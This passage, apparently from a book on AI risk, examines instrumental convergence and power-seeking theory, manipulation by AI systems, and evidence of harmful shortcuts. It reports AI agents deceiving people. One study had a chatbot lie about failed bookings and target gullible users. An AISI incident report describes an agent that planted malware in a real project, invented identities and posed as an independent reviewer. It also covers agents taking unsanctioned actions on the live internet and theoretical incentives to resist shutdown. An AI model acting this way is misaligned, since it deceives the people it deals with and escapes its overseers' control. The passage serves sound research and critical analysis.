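So far, predicting a harmful sub-goal has required knowing the task. The agent with the software fix had a reason to frighten a maintainer, and the gym agent had a reason to shorten a waitlist. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, we can predict some sub-goals without knowing the task, because they help with almost any task. Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Most of the controversy is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

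### Two lists

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes the convergent sub-goals that Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Four appear on both lists under different names.

| Sub-goal | Omohundro | Bostrom | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | yes | yes | A destroyed agent can do nothing more for its goal. |
| Keeping the same final goal | yes | yes | A future self with another goal would work for that one instead. |
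| Becoming more intelligent | yes | yes | Better predictions and plans make success more likely. |
| Gathering resources | yes | yes | Money, energy and computing power are useful in most plans. |
| Being rational | yes | no | Inconsistent choices waste resources that the goal could use. |
| Preventing "counterfeit utility" | yes | no | Tampering with its own measure of success would achieve nothing. |
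| Perfecting technology | no | yes | Better tools get more out of the same resources. |

Bostrom wrote that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would usually "care instrumentally to some degree" about it, but he did not say how strongly agents would pursue these sub-goals. Some of the reasons for pursuing them also depend on the final goal. An agent that wants a bridge built gains nothing by tampering with its own measure of success, but an agent whose final goal is a high score might gain a great deal.

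Later writers often speak of power instead of the separate sub-goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of these sub-goals are ways of having or getting power. Resources and information make an agent better able to achieve its goals, and an agent that no longer exists has no power.

### One outcome against two

A simple choice shows how agents with different goals can end up with the same sub-goal. Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between outcomes B and C. We know nothing about the agent's preferences, so we treat every ranking of the three outcomes as equally likely.

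There are six possible rankings, and A comes first in two of them. One third of such agents therefore go left, and two thirds go right. If there are n outcomes to choose from behind the right door, A is the favourite in only one case out of n + 1, so the share of agents that go right is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Ninety per cent of agents choose the right-hand door when there are nine outcomes behind it, and 99 per cent do when there are 99. They don't have to value the door itself. An agent that likes B best and C least goes through the same door as an agent with the opposite preferences.

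Now let A be the outcome in which somebody switches the agent off. An agent that stays on can still steer towards many different outcomes, so most random preferences favour staying on. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a similar game in which an agent may take a prize each day, and taking one ends the game. An agent with random desires will probably decline the first prize, because it would take that prize only if it preferred it to every later one.

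The calculation assumes that the agent loses nothing by keeping its options open and will get whatever it later chooses. The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If we divided A into ten versions and let agents choose among them, most would go left.

### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad restates in simplified form. Their agent moves through an environment with a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. A reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and so plays the part of the agent's goal. Let V* be the total discounted reward that the agent collects from state s onwards if it always acts in the best way for R. The power of the state is then

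$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The expectation averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Power in this sense is how well an agent can expect to do from a given state when we don't know its goal.

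For example, suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of one half. If the agent has one move left and can choose any of n other states, where it must then stay, its current state has a power of n/(n + 1). This is the same fraction as in the door example, because in both cases the agent gets the best of n random draws.

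The theorem compares two states by the futures the agent can reach from them. Suppose that, after we swap the names of some states, every future available from the first state is also available from the second. The second state then has at least as much power as the first for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the second state as favour the first.

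A companion theorem about actions shows that, under similar conditions, it is usually optimal to enter whichever of two regions has more possible futures, as long as the agent cannot reach either region any other way. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room with slightly more possibilities on the right, or shut down permanently. Most reward functions favour the right room over the left one and either room over shutdown, which offers only one future.

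The theorem covers agents that act optimally, which no real system does. It also counts reward functions regardless of how an agent would acquire one. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Other researchers have changed some of these assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their agent divides resources among the regions of its world, and using them produces new resources at the next step. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theorem from optimal agents to a broad class of decision procedures that can serve different goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that their argument is mathematical and not an experiment.

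### When power can be ranked

Tarsney wanted a result that does not require rewards at every step or a particular kind of environment. His agent faces a decision tree where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Every path ends in an outcome, so each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

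His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must not favour any outcome over another, must not rule out any range of utilities, and must give zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally.

Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the agent has no use for the extra lotteries, it chooses between the positions at random. But if the better position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent can improve on whatever lottery it would have picked in the weaker position by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The random agent is then practically certain to choose the better position, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

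Survival fits this result if we idealise a little. A destroyed agent gets a single lottery, namely whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival can only add to its options. Free information adds options too, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney is less sure about resources, because the claim that money or energy helps with every possible goal requires more idealisation.

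Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney therefore also compares how wide a range of lotteries each option offers, regardless of which outcomes those lotteries favour. He shows that a random agent is still more likely to choose the wider range if that range has room to spare in every direction. Otherwise, the extra choice may make no difference. Suppose one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second option lets the agent choose between a lottery with the first two chances swapped and one that favours outcome 2 even more. The second option offers more choice, but only the half of random agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 want it.

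He also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might have two options that affect four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first option. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So nobody can rank the two options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

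An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power has significant downsides.

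He leaves open how many agents would seek power if they might fail. A simple case gives some idea. Suppose the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent can accept one outcome, or it can make a bid for power that succeeds with probability p. If the bid succeeds, the agent picks the best of n other outcomes, and if the bid fails, it gets an outcome worth 0. The share of agents that make the bid is

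$$p\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 99 outcomes to choose from, 89 per cent of agents make the bid if it has a 90 per cent chance of success, but just under 10 per cent do if it has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of success matters far more here than the number of outcomes, since even unlimited choice would not raise the share of agents making the bid above that chance. The numbers would change if failure were less bad or the alternative better. Tarsney says a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

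An agent can have power in his sense without leaving anyone else worse off. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all like the same toppings, and all would give way if one of them asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires, and looks for choices that those desires would favour. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to make choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

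The bias against chance arises because a gamble's value averages over good and bad outcomes. Its value to Sia is therefore probably middling, whereas a certain outcome is more often either very good or very bad. This makes the certain outcome more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst. The bias can even count against becoming more intelligent, because Sia can't foresee what it would choose afterwards.

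Gallow separates having choices from staying alive by having Sia play Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, it will probably play the first round, because most of the available plans begin that way.

The game works as a counterexample only because the safe option leaves Sia with no further choices. Ordinarily, an agent that survives has many more choices than one that dies, so the bias Gallow himself identifies, towards options that leave more choices for later, will usually favour survival. Gallow has shown that survival is not useful in every situation, but Bostrom claimed only that it is useful in a wide range of them.

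Gallow and Tarsney also disagree because they make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Tarsney treats being destroyed and surviving without doing anything as roughly the same outcome. Gallow allows Sia to prefer one to the other, and an agent that wants strongly enough to be destroyed has no use for the extra options.

Clark replies that the case for survival does not depend on desires being random, because an agent that stops too early achieves less of any goal that takes time. This is true, but it shows only that survival would help, and Clark concedes that we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how strong the incentive is. Gallow makes the same point about himself. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because the money would not be worth the time it took to get.

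### Giving up a goal

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require the sub-goal of keeping one's final goal. Southan, posting as Rhyss, summarises their paper on what they call the timing problem. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and gives up this goal on Tuesday. On Monday it was still doing what the goal required. By Wednesday it no longer has the goal, so it isn't neglecting anything it wants. The agent never has the goal while failing to take the necessary means to it, so giving up the goal doesn't violate instrumental rationality.

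Even if this is right, the prediction may still hold. An agent deciding whether to change its goal compares the two futures by its current goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the future in which it keeps the goal contains more paperclips, so it will keep it. It can do this whether or not abandoning the goal would be irrational.

Gallow finds a bias in the same direction. In his example, Sia can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Changing its desires leads to one outcome and keeping them leaves a choice of two, even if Sia also cares about whether its desires have changed. As in the example with the doors, if each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, two thirds of such agents keep their desires. There are exceptions, such as another of his agents, which wants above all to press a certain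 button that will change its desires.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* calls the problem a debate over words, and says the systems to fear are those that want something as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not we call it a goal. That seems fair about the danger. But the timing objection does identify an assumption that somebody still has to justify, which is that an artificial agent would hold its goals so firmly. Tarsney simply assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change.

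### Compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Doing nothing can sometimes promote a goal. For example, a job applicant who will get the post unless he does something, such as sending a follow-up email, serves his goal best by doing nothing. Sharadin considers the natural definition that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, but this definition rules out such cases.

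Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. In his example, eating people would help a man called Brett more than eating poison, whatever Brett wants, since poison would kill him. Brett therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, which should worry us only if those are his only choices. It would be misleading to leave out the comparison and say that he has a reason to eat people.

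The same goes for resources. Gathering an extreme amount promotes nearly any goal better than gathering none, but agents seldom have to choose between those two. The case for danger depends on the claim that an extreme amount promotes nearly any goal better than a moderate amount does, which Sharadin thinks is false. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars makes him no more likely to get it than one dollar does.

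One reply is that success is rarely certain. This is also why the AI that wanted exactly 15 widgets had a reason to seek control. An agent with a million dollars could keep a second shop open in case the first one closed. So more resources may promote a great many modest goals, if any increase in the probability of success counts. But the increase is tiny once that probability is close to 1, and Sharadin suspects that it usually gives the agent only a very weak reason to seek more resources. The worry is more serious for goals that are hard to achieve, such as curing every disease.

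### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but objects to how much people infer from this. He separates three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. Some things would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue them.
3. These agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

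Agents have more than one goal, so the first claim does not imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim is much stronger still, since most people pursue money to some degree but very few want to rule the world.

He thinks the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not establish the third claim. Their definition of power covers any improvement in an agent's ability to achieve its goals, so an agent that becomes better able to save the whales is seeking power. That alone is no reason to fear it.

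Defenders of the thesis can reply that an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power would have much more to gain than a bank robber. Tarsney's result supports this, but only for agents that do not care what happens to people. An agent that cares about people even moderately could value near-absolute power for its other goals and still refuse to take it from humanity.

Ordinary harm, such as inventing supporters for a software fix, does not depend on the third claim at all.

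### Are trained systems like random draws?

The formal results treat an agent's goals as random to represent complete ignorance about them. Developers know something about their systems' goals because they choose the training. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will be random or nearly random.

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions about a particular agent from reshuffled versions of its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If somebody swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. But given his upbringing, he could not easily have had the swapped values, so how he would act with them is little evidence of how he will act. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning the values rank some crime highest, but he doesn't become any more likely to commit one.

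Thorstad also imagines developers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its choices, which undermines the original argument about shutdown.

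Defenders can answer that in the real world, unlike in Dreamland, possibilities differ in ways that matter for many goals. For example, a running agent can cure a disease or win a game, while one that is switched off cannot. This seems right, but it relies on knowing which differences agents are likely to care about, so the argument can no longer start from complete ignorance of their goals.

Training could make power-seeking less likely than it would be if an AI's goals were chosen at random. A model that learns from human writing learns what people value, and developers can reward it for respecting those values. Thorstad thinks that even imperfect moral learning would lead a superintelligent system to prefer shutting down over disempowering humanity.

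But training could have the opposite effect. If money, information and influence are common sub-tasks, as tailcalled argued, an agent may learn a habit of acquiring them during training, as the agent in the chest game did with keys. With a random goal, that agent would have had no particular interest in keys. Krakovna and Kramar's argument also suggests that goals that fit the training equally well can still lead an agent to avoid shutdown in a situation the training didn't cover.

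An agent may also have preferences about its own actions, including a dislike of seeking power. Tarsney observes that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so random agents might still seek power more often than not. But a developer who can reliably train an agent to dislike seeking power does know something about its preferences. The theorems would still be true, but they would no longer predict how that agent behaves.

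## Why people become means or obstacles

Several convergent sub-goals depend on other people. An agent usually has to get money, passwords, private information and permission from somebody. Computing power belongs to companies whose staff decide who may use it. A plan that reaches beyond the agent's own computer will therefore often require a person to believe or do something.

For the agent with the software fix, the maintainer is a means to its goal as long as he might accept the change, and an obstacle once he refuses. Either way, his opinion is part of what separates the present state from the goal, like a disk on the wrong peg in the Tower of Hanoi. An agent changes someone's mind mostly by sending messages. A language model can write many kinds, because its training text is full of people explaining, pleading, flattering and threatening.

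Trying to change what someone believes in order to reach a goal is usually harmless. A clear bug report, for example, aims to change what a maintainer believes. Problems start when a less honest message would work better, and it is hard to say exactly where honest influence ends.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Suppose the fix stops the crash but makes some other programs slower. The agent could tell the maintainer about the slowdown and argue that the fix is still worth having. This is honest persuasion, because he gets the relevant facts and makes up his own mind. Telling him that it had found no slowdown would be deception. Playing on his guilt about neglected users would be manipulation, even if those users existed. The threat to publish his old quarrel would be coercion, because he would understand the threat and might give in to avoid something worse.

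Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the many definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on four criteria:

- incentive: influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training;
- intent: the system appears to reason or plan about how the influence serves some objective;
- covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour;
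- harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

People disagree about the borders between persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Carroll and colleagues draw them using covertness. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, coercion if the person knows but does not agree, and manipulation if the person does not notice it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn against tying the two too closely. The maintainer might recognise that a message plays on his guilt and feel guilty all the same. He hasn't agreed to this, but nobody has taken away his choices, so his case doesn't fit any of the three categories well.

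It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to be covert. Someone may know that she is talking to an AI system but not know how its developers trained it or which of her remarks it responds to. If that is enough, nearly all influence by AI systems is covert. Asking people whether they noticed the influence doesn't settle this, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

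Harm is just as hard to define. When a government makes organ donation the default, far more people register, mostly because opting out takes effort. One could call this beneficial manipulation, or one could say that bypassing people's deliberation harms them whatever the result. To measure harm, researchers also have to compare a person with how she would have turned out without the system, which is hard because people change their minds anyway. Some writers avoid the difficulty by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition includes a program that picks maths exercises, since its purpose is to change what pupils believe about maths.

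An incentive to manipulate people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to do it. A language model can imitate a manipulative character from a novel without gaining anything by it, and a system that would gain from manipulating people may never learn how.

Intent is the criterion that matters most for instrumental reasoning, because it separates a system that plans to mislead somebody from one that does so by accident. Without it, a system that tries things at random during training could count as a manipulator because of one misleading message. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Checking this requires knowing what the system foresaw, which nobody can directly observe in a language model. A less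 demanding account of human manipulation requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. This fairly describes an agent that cares only about acceptance.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer an AI system's intention from the intentions of its designers or users, or from the product's purpose. They could instead ask only whether somebody should have foreseen the harm, as they do in negligence cases.

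Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Deception doesn't require a false statement. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about real recent crashes and leave her with a false idea of the danger. Checking whether each sentence in the agent's messages to the maintainer is true would not catch this kind of deception.

### A causal test for incentives

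People can often work out a system's incentives before it acts by looking at what its decisions affect and how it is scored, even though its intent is hidden. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test. The test uses a diagram of the system's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the system's objective, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. The system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its objective.

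One example is a recommender system that chooses posts to show a user and gets a higher score when the user clicks more. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect clicks indirectly by changing the user's opinions. The system can therefore have an incentive to control those opinions. It has no incentive to control the opinions the user held beforehand, even though they also affect clicks, because the posts can't change them.

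The exact definition uses an imagined case. Let D be the system's decision, X the thing in question and U the system's total score. Now imagine that the system acts as it really does, but that X turns out as it would have after some other decision d. The score in this imagined case is U with the subscript X<sub>d</sub>. The system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

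$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\,U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^{D}\,\big]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\,U\mid \mathrm{pa}^{D}\,\big]$$

where pa<sup>D</sup> is what the system knows when it decides. In other words, the system's effect on X makes a difference to its score.

Suppose a system scored on clicks can show a user either 100 posts about gardening or 100 angry posts about politics. The gardening posts leave her opinions moderate, and she clicks on 30 of them. The angry posts make her a partisan, and she clicks on 50 of them, so the system's best policy is to show the angry posts. If she saw the angry posts but her opinions stayed moderate, she would click on only 20. The system therefore has an incentive to control her opinions. It shows her angry posts only because they make her a partisan, since gardening posts would get more clicks if her opinions could not change.

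Everitt and colleagues describe a similar concern. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its score by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

They prove that the path is both necessary and sufficient for such an incentive to be possible. Whether the incentive exists depends on the actual quantities, such as how often each group clicks. If partisans clicked exactly as often as moderates, the system would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well its author knows what affects what. A missing path is more informative, because it rules the incentive out. Even then, the system can do harm as a side effect. The agent that kept sending reminders would have annoyed the maintainer even though it had no incentive to do so.

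In the case of the software fix, a path leads from the agent's messages, through the maintainer's beliefs, to his approval. But the path is the same whether the agent explains the fix honestly or lies about it, so the test cannot tell persuasion from deception. It shows where an agent has a reason to influence somebody. Which kind of influence the agent chooses depends on what works and on how much weight it gives to harm, as in the earlier scoring example. (A different objective can sometimes remove the path altogether.)

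An incentive is also different from an intention, and an agent can have an incentive without ever acting on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an agent has an incentive of this kind if the best policies would benefit from control over something, whereas its intentions depend on why it actually chose its policy.

It is hard to tell whether real recommender systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues note that social media companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down the rankings, as one would expect if their systems had learned that such posts bring clicks. But publishers' habits and users' own tastes could explain much of this, and companies rarely let outsiders examine their systems. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the period over which developers score a system matters. No single post can make somebody addicted, but a system scored over months could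 gradually change a user.

### Training on users' approval

Influencing the user can raise a chatbot's score even more directly, because the user may be the one who gives it. Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgments of paid raters, but a thumbs-up from a user is free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what might happen if developers trained chatbots directly on users' approval.

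The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more answers like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

In one setting, the user wants to book a trip and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Admitting the error tends to earn a thumbs-down. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea, or carry on as if it had never tried to book. In other settings it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with political views, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. The harmful behaviour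 appeared within a few rounds of training.

All the simulated users in these experiments rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy conversations again with a mixture of users. Only 2 per cent, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their worst impulses. The rest came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the first. No single way of answering would have pleased both groups, so the model had to treat them differently to get the highest score. The same behaviour appeared when the descriptions left out the hints of gullibility.

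This targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. The model trained on the mixture scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training. A test made up of ordinary questions will seldom include the kind of user the model has learned to exploit.

The researchers' attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. They added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This made little difference in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of it instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

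When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful answers as good for the user's well-being, though it occasionally stated a plainly harmful motive. Neither is strong evidence of the model's intent, because its written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answer. Training could also produce these results without any intent, since it strengthens whatever behavior earns approval.

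The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions, and so decided that some of them would reward harmful answers. They reply that the argument needs only a small minority of such users, and that another group, working at the same time, found a milder effect with real people. That group's models, trained on human judgments, learned to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions.

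More recent evidence comes from Hacker Opus, which helped with a terrorist plot only when it expected a grade. Unlike the model in the earlier experiment, it was not trained on user feedback, and it responded to a grader rather than a vulnerable user. But both models behaved well most of the time and badly where bad behaviour had earned a high score.

### How well AI systems persuade people

An agent's chance of influencing somebody depends on its skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people who are good at persuasion, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results are evidence of how well the models can do it, but not of how often they would try without being asked.

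In the first three experiments, participants in an online survey rated how strongly they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders raised agreement compared with the control group, and how many points better the AI models did.

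| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people, recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the ten issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, the researchers also gave them a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but this could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI average.

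The AI models wrote about 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more such claims were more persuasive.

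This suggests that the models won by giving people more information, but inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on whoever builds and deploys the system. An agent scored only on whether it persuades somebody has little reason to check its facts, and it could deceive people without planning to.

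In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the average donation was about 7 pence higher with the canvassers and about 21 pence higher with the AI model.

Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither group's effect on donations was still detectable. Lasting changes of opinion are therefore much harder to produce than immediate ones, but an agent that needs an approval, a password or a payment may need the other person to agree only once.

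Other limits of the study matter more for the maintainer. The participants were paid to read long messages from a stranger and could not test what they read, whereas a maintainer can run the code. The AI models' lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

### Invented identities

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get the volunteers who run a real open-source project to accept a change to their code, and invented people to support the change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing the agent. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test as a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, in which an agent has to reach a goal such as finding protected data.

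The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, searched the open internet for terms connected with the exercise. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog, the agent found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It decided to get malicious code into the project and presented its change as a fix for a crash.

The agent then tried to influence the maintainers who could approve the change. It researched them, wrote to them under invented names and sent them files. The Decoder reports that the agent switched to Danish with a maintainer who spoke it. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and say that the code was fine. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, it would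 wait a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its verification. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

It did not succeed. A maintainer refused the change, and the person who tested the suspicious code did so in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said the margin was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

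AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

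AISI explains the behaviour mainly by the agent's persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept looking for a way to reach it, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But AISI also lists circumstances that made the behaviour more likely:

- The agents had open internet access, which AISI had allowed so that they could download tools.
- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, in order to measure what the models could do at most.
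- Some of the task instructions contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use social engineering (tricking people in order to get access) or not to act against targets on the open internet.

Internet access and the absence of cyber filters partly explain why agents attacked real targets. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions, which do not apply to the public versions of these models. But in some runs, the agent went beyond the scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. Internet access let the agent contact the maintainers, and the missing filters removed an obstacle, but neither required it to invent a reviewer.

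AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it thought everything was a fictional test. An agent that thinks the maintainers are characters in an exercise may be willing to deceive them and still refuse to deceive people it believes are real. The summary of its reasoning suggests that it planned the second account's comment for its effect on readers. That would meet a fairly ordinary standard of intent, but so would an author planning how one character will fool another. The agent's beliefs made no difference to the maintainers, who received the same messages either way.

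The agent also seems to have had the wrong project. If so, getting the maintainers to accept the change would not have solved the exercise. Taylor's warning about misguided power-seeking fits this case in one respect, even though the agent wasn't seeking power for its own sake. The agent carried out the individual steps with some skill, in two languages and under several names, but the plan could not work.

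AISI said the incident was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. When it published its account in August, it said it intended to have METR review the incident independently and was still working out the scope. It promised tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of agents during tests, and published an update on its security changes on 1 October. On 28 September, AISI also reported a new evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind more often than the company's earlier models.

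## How often present systems choose harmful shortcuts

The incident at the UK institute, in which an agent invented a reviewer, is evidence that such agents can behave this way, but not of how often they do so at work. To estimate the frequency, researchers have to give agents ordinary jobs, make a useful but forbidden option available, and count how many agents take it without encouragement.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

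Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven jobs of this sort. In each one, the agent works at a command line in a small simulated workplace with documents, logs and tools. The documents describe an official way to do the job, but the agent can also find a shortcut that its instructions do not mention.

| Job | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
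| Get an audit report on a token ledger to pass | Reconcile the records and run the official check | Make a transfer into a restricted reserve |
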